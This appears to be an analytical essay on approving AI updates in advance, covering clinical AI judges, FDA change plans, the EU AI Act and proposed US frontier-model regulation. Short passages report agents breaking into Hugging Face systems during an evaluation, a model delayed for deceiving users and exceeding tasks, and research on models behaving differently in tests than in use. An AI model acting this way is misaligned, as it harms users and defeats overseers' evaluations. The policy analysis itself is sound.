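Abou Mrad and colleagues review evidence that the problem is realistic:

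- Across eight designs, AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed.
- In an evaluation of a pediatric system, judges asked for a pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.
- In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.
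- A prompt meant to make models less overconfident improved their safety score by 24.7 points with one judge and 13.1 points with another. It also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

High overall agreement with clinicians can hide such failures. Suppose 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, and a judge passes all five and wrongly flags five safe ones. It agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes, but its sensitivity to unsafe notes is zero. Using several judges helps only partly, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. For the same reason, a judge that is independent of the manufacturer, as the FDA expects, can still miss the device's errors.

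The paper therefore proposes that an AI judge may suggest an update but should not provide the only evidence for it. Clinicians who had no part in developing the judge or choosing the update would compare the new version with the old one, without knowing which was which or how the judge had scored them. They would use cases the developers had never seen and pass marks set in advance. The manufacturer would document this evaluation in the Modification Protocol of its change control plan. A minor, low-risk change might need only this comparison and a gradual release, while a broad, risky one would need a study in clinical practice.

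The proposal is reasonable, but the evidence for it is still preliminary. Of the article's 66 references, 19 are preprints, which have not gone through peer review, and several of its claims rest mainly on them. The authors acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their requirements are practical. One author co-founded a company that develops infrastructure for clinical AI.

Independent review would also use up much of the time that a change plan saves, especially if the foundation model changes every few months. Even if clinicians read 300 of a new version's answers and found no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1%. A company with a limited budget for clinicians would do best to have them focus on situations where a wrong answer could cause the most harm.

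## Whether the approach could govern general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the idea behind change plans well beyond medicine. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system, a company must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", but changes that the company specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

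### The EU's exemption for planned changes

One group of high-risk systems is AI in products that already need an outside check under EU law, including most medical devices that use AI. The other is AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and sorting emergency calls. In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for both groups. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. Nobody has yet tested the exemption in practice.

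Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, planned changes to systems that keep learning after they go on sale do not count as substantial modifications. Article 3(23) treats locked systems that a company retrains similarly, because it defines a substantial modification partly as a change the company did not foresee or plan in the first assessment.

In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) point out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. They also find no direct equivalent of "substantial modification" in EU device law. Until official standards appear, they would treat retraining as substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. If regulators applied this cautious reading to planned retraining too, the exemption for planned changes would cover very little, because companies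 retrain models to change their performance.

González and colleagues write that neither the EU nor the FDA clarifies what counts as better or worse performance. For example, an update might detect more disease in older patients but less in younger ones. They want the manufacturer to state before approval how it would weigh such a result and how large a change must be to count.

For medical devices, a notified body, an outside organization designated by an EU government, reviews the planned changes. González and her co-authors cite a July 2023 count in which only seven of 35 notified bodies offered an audit within a year, so an exemption from repeat assessments could be worth even more to a company in Europe than in the US. But for most of the listed uses, the Act lets the company carry out the assessment itself. The maker of a hiring program could write its own list of permitted changes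 and then approve it without outside review.

The exemption doesn't apply to general-purpose models themselves. Their developers have separate duties, mainly to document the models and, for the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. Article 43(4) becomes relevant when another company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model. Khan and Saeed describe a hypothetical case in which a company sells a program that sorts patients by urgency, and the owner of the underlying model retrains it. The program now ranks patients differently, although its maker changed nothing. Khan and Saeed think the maker should return to the last validated version, repeat its tests and go through a new conformity assessment. The maker can only do that if the model's owner still runs the old version. They concede that, unless its contract requires it, the maker may be unable to force an owner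 outside the EU even to hand over documentation.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Several American proposals go further and would have a regulator approve the most advanced general-purpose models, often called frontier models, before release. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may go on to the next stage.

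The two powers reinforce each other. A company that needs the regulator's approval will test more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator wants. It will also try to keep a good reputation with the agency, because most of its future profit depends on products the agency hasn't yet reviewed. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that large technology firms can plan for fines as a cost of business, but a company that can't enter the market earns nothing. The institute nevertheless calls "FDA for AI" a blunt instrument for the debate, and examines the agency's functions separately. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval of frontier models but lists several steps that governments should seriously pursue before applying it.

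On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that future models might go through a process so that companies release them only after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that President Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead directed agencies to build a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defense, and to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security argues that the order rules out an FDA for AI while building the measuring tool that a binding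 system would need.

Ten days later the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models anyway, barring foreign nationals from using them, even inside the US. Anthropic shut the models down because it could not enforce the restriction. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access ended on June 12 and resumed on July 1.

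Congress has several competing AI bills. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* covers two bills that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

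| Measure | Status | Who could stop a model | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026 | Nobody, under the order itself | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | The federal government | The model is dangerous |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026 | A new federal department | Breach of its safety rules, with a pause on advanced development until they exist |
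| Anthropic's draft | Circulated by October 2026 | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage |

None of these bills was law by December 1, 2026, when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and one of the FRONTIER Act's authors was reworking it to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) predicts that industry and government will instead converge on something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers.

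### The arguments for and against

The best argument for approval in advance is that some harms can't be put right later. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds only work if someone can pay for the damage afterwards. Nobody can pay for a catastrophic harm, so legal controls have to come first. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for FDA-style approval, according to Shibu (2026) in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. He notes that a drug company has to convince the FDA that its product is safe, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and considers this the least that society should ask of AI companies.

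Critics reply that AI moves too fast. In a Sky News Arabia article, the analyst Alan Al-Qareh says that a drug takes ten years to reach patients while an AI model is obsolete in six months, and that only the richest companies could afford the process. The FDA reviews most medical software much faster than drugs, but even its reviews of changed retinal systems took slightly more than six months on average. Change plans address this problem, but they have received little attention in the debate about an FDA for AI. A regulator could approve a model together with a range of successors, if anyone could describe the successors well enough.

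*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* raises a constitutional objection. AI models produce text and other expression, so requiring permission before release looks like a prior restraint on speech, which American courts rarely allow. The objection seems strong against a regulator that reviews what a model may say about politics, but weaker against one that tests whether a model can break into a power company's computers.

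Political abuse is a more practical worry. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) expects an approval agency to favor large companies and punish those that the president dislikes. Yet he thinks the treatment of Anthropic in June was worse than an FDA would have been. The government gave only verbal evidence, no public standard defined what would make the models safe, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. An agency set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. Londoño's comparison carries more weight because he opposes FDA-style approval. It suggests that a government without formal power to refuse approval may improvise that power when it becomes alarmed.

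### A bounded task with a known right answer

Retinal screening suits the FDA's approach unusually well because the software performs one diagnostic task for a defined group of patients. The agency could therefore weigh a specific error against a specific benefit.

A frontier model writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs, so no list of its uses would be complete. A regulator can't weigh benefits against risks without knowing how people will use the product, but it could list hazards and set a limit for each. The executive order takes this approach with its test of cyber abilities, and Anthropic's draft lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

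A medical change plan allows only the improvements it names, so the FDA's hypothetical intensive care alarm might need further review once it could predict a crisis. A list of hazards gives a regulator something to test, but it allows everything not listed, including abilities that nobody predicted. Such abilities are a normal result of training a general-purpose model.

The reference standard is harder to replace. Expert graders with better photographs and OCT scans could say which of IDx's patients had the disease. Some tests of frontier models also have a clear answer, because an attack on a test computer either succeeds or fails. But no panel can say whether a model is safe to release to hundreds of millions of people. Carpenter and Ezell consider this one of the two greatest obstacles. Drug regulators know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and see them often enough to calculate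 a rate, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

Statistics are of little help with very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million representative uses with no failures.

### Tests that predict behavior in use

Because the operators and patients in the IDx-DR trial resembled those in later clinical use, the trial could show that the software did worse in clinics than on stored images.

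Frontier models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure reliably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks, and at least one model had already reached that level. A regulator that set a ceiling of 40 hours could not use these tasks to tell whether a new version was above or below it. The measure also concerns ability and provides little information about how much harm a model will do.

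Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behavior, to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008. Those tests missed the crisis because none included a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also cite research on whether training could produce models that behave well in tests but differently in use. A retinal algorithm doesn't have this problem because it processes photographs from trials and clinics in exactly the same way.

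Testing can itself be dangerous. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Running a bad retinal algorithm on stored photographs hurts nobody, so the FDA can let a company build and test a new version before anyone outside reviews it. With frontier models, outside review at that stage may come too late. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should approve some work, such as a very large training run, before any deployment is planned.

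### Separate versions and a way back

A change plan depends on being able to tell versions apart. Eyenuk could run EyeArt v2.1.0 and v2.2.0 on the same photographs and compare the results because each version was a fixed program with a fixed task.

The parameters of a frontier model can be just as fixed, but what the model can do also depends on the software around it. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the same puzzles, 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. A regulator that had approved the model based on the first score would have approved a much less capable system than customers could build. Carpenter and Ezell add that customers can retrain a model on their own data, and they doubt that regulators can easily tell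 when a modified model has become a new one.

Authorizing the finished product, as the FDA does with medical devices, works when one company sells a product for one purpose. A developer that sells access to a model has thousands of customers who each build something different, and many of them couldn't test it as thoroughly as the developer can.

Returning to an earlier version is easier, at least for models that run only on the developer's servers. The June episode shows that a company can withdraw a model quickly, although the businesses that relied on it suffered. But once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can recall it. Thieves might also obtain a model that was never on sale. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with drugs that fail in trials, which mostly go unused.

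Withdrawing a version also doesn't undo the harm it has caused. If an update to a retinal diagnostic system wrongly clears patients, the clinic can call them back, and most would still benefit from treatment. But if a general-purpose model helps someone attack a hospital network, restoring the previous version would not repair the network.

### An authority that can refuse

The FDA has power largely because unclear evidence keeps a device off the market or leaves the company without a change plan.

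Anthropic's draft has the opposite default, allowing a release to go ahead if independent evaluators are uncertain about its risk. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a judge to suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Current tests measure the strongest models poorly, so uncertain results would probably be common, and the choice of default may matter more than the size of the threshold.

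The EU's position is between the two. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release.

An authority also needs enough staff and information to judge what companies tell it. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that no similar oversight of frontier developers existed when they wrote. The power to refuse approval also doesn't guarantee that companies will keep their promises afterwards. They cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research.

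Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. The FDA's own powers grew over decades. A 1906 law let the government act only against drugs already on sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Regulators could likewise learn what to measure from weaker rules for AI, such as incident reporting. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, however, that the worst harms might occur before regulators have learned this.

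### Limits that developers set for themselves

In the meantime, the closest equivalent to a change plan for frontier models is the developer's own safety framework, which names dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards the company will have in place when a model reaches them. Like a change plan, it sets limits before the next version exists. The company also judges whether a model has reached a limit, as a device maker does when it tests an update.

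A predetermined change control plan and an AI developer's own safety framework differ most when a limit becomes inconvenient. A device maker that wants to relax a test in its plan generally has to file a new submission. Anthropic needed nobody's permission in February 2026 when it rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

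There is a reasonable case for the revision, since a company that pauses alone may lose the market to a less careful rival. The same risk is also an argument for a rule that binds every company. IDx didn't have to worry that a competitor would skip its trial and sell an unauthorized retinal system to the same American clinics. A national rule for frontier models would remove only part of the pressure, since foreign developers could carry on.

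Voluntary limits can still have an effect. Sky News Arabia reports that OpenAI put off the release of a new model in the fall of 2026 after tests showed that the model tended to deceive users and go beyond the tasks they had set. OpenAI gave up revenue by waiting. But no outside body had required the delay, and none could have overturned a decision to release the model.

In September 2026 OpenAI also made a proposal on safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Engineers use them for nuclear plants and railways. Writing one before training begins would suit frontier models better than a medical change plan does, because it would cover the period when the company builds and tests the model. The safety case would amount to approval only if someone outside the company could read it and reject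 it.

### Who may approve changes in advance

Through section 515C, Congress gave the FDA authority to accept future changes. Elected representatives can amend that law, and companies can challenge the agency in court. This gives a change plan more legitimacy than a company's promise, even when the two are worded similarly.

The manufacturer still has a large influence on the result because it drafts the plan, proposing the measures, the test data and the size of an acceptable loss. FDA reviewers can object, but they start from the company's draft and may know less about the algorithm than the company does.

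Patients and clinicians can comment on the FDA's general guidance but not on a particular plan, which is confidential during the review and only partly public later. This matters because not every choice in a plan is technical. The margin in Fibresolve's plan, for example, could have allowed a new version to find about a quarter fewer patients with a fatal disease. Specialists can calculate that loss, but patients have as good a claim as engineers to be heard on whether easier updates justify it.

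Public consultation on every plan would be slow, and companies would object to revealing their intentions to competitors. The FDA could instead publish the proposed pass marks for autonomous devices and consult patient groups only on those. It would also help if plans expired after a few years, so that someone could reconsider the risks. When the FDA authorizes a plan in 2026, it accepts risks on behalf of people who will use a version that may not exist until 2030.

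Deciding who may accept the risk is harder for frontier models because the people at risk may never have used them. A patient agrees to a retinal exam and can ask for a specialist instead, but someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack had no such choice. Neither the developer nor its customers can accept that risk for other people, so the case for a decision by a public body is stronger than it is for medical software, even though the technical conditions for making one are worse.

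Supporters and some critics of approval agree that a law is needed. Londoño wants Congress to limit what the executive branch can do to AI companies, while the Common Dreams article calls for a law that lets public authorities stop them. Anthropic's draft shows a danger in leaving the details to the industry. A device maker writes its change control plan under a statute written by others, whereas Anthropic has drafted the statute too, including the threshold at which the government could stop its models.

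Public opinion gives Congress only a rough guide. A paper on frontier regulation, quoted by AI Now Institute, cites a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does, but most people had not yet used a chatbot. In a November 2026 NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues, who reported that poll, do not indicate whether these voters wanted an agency to approve new models, let alone to approve future changes to them in advance.
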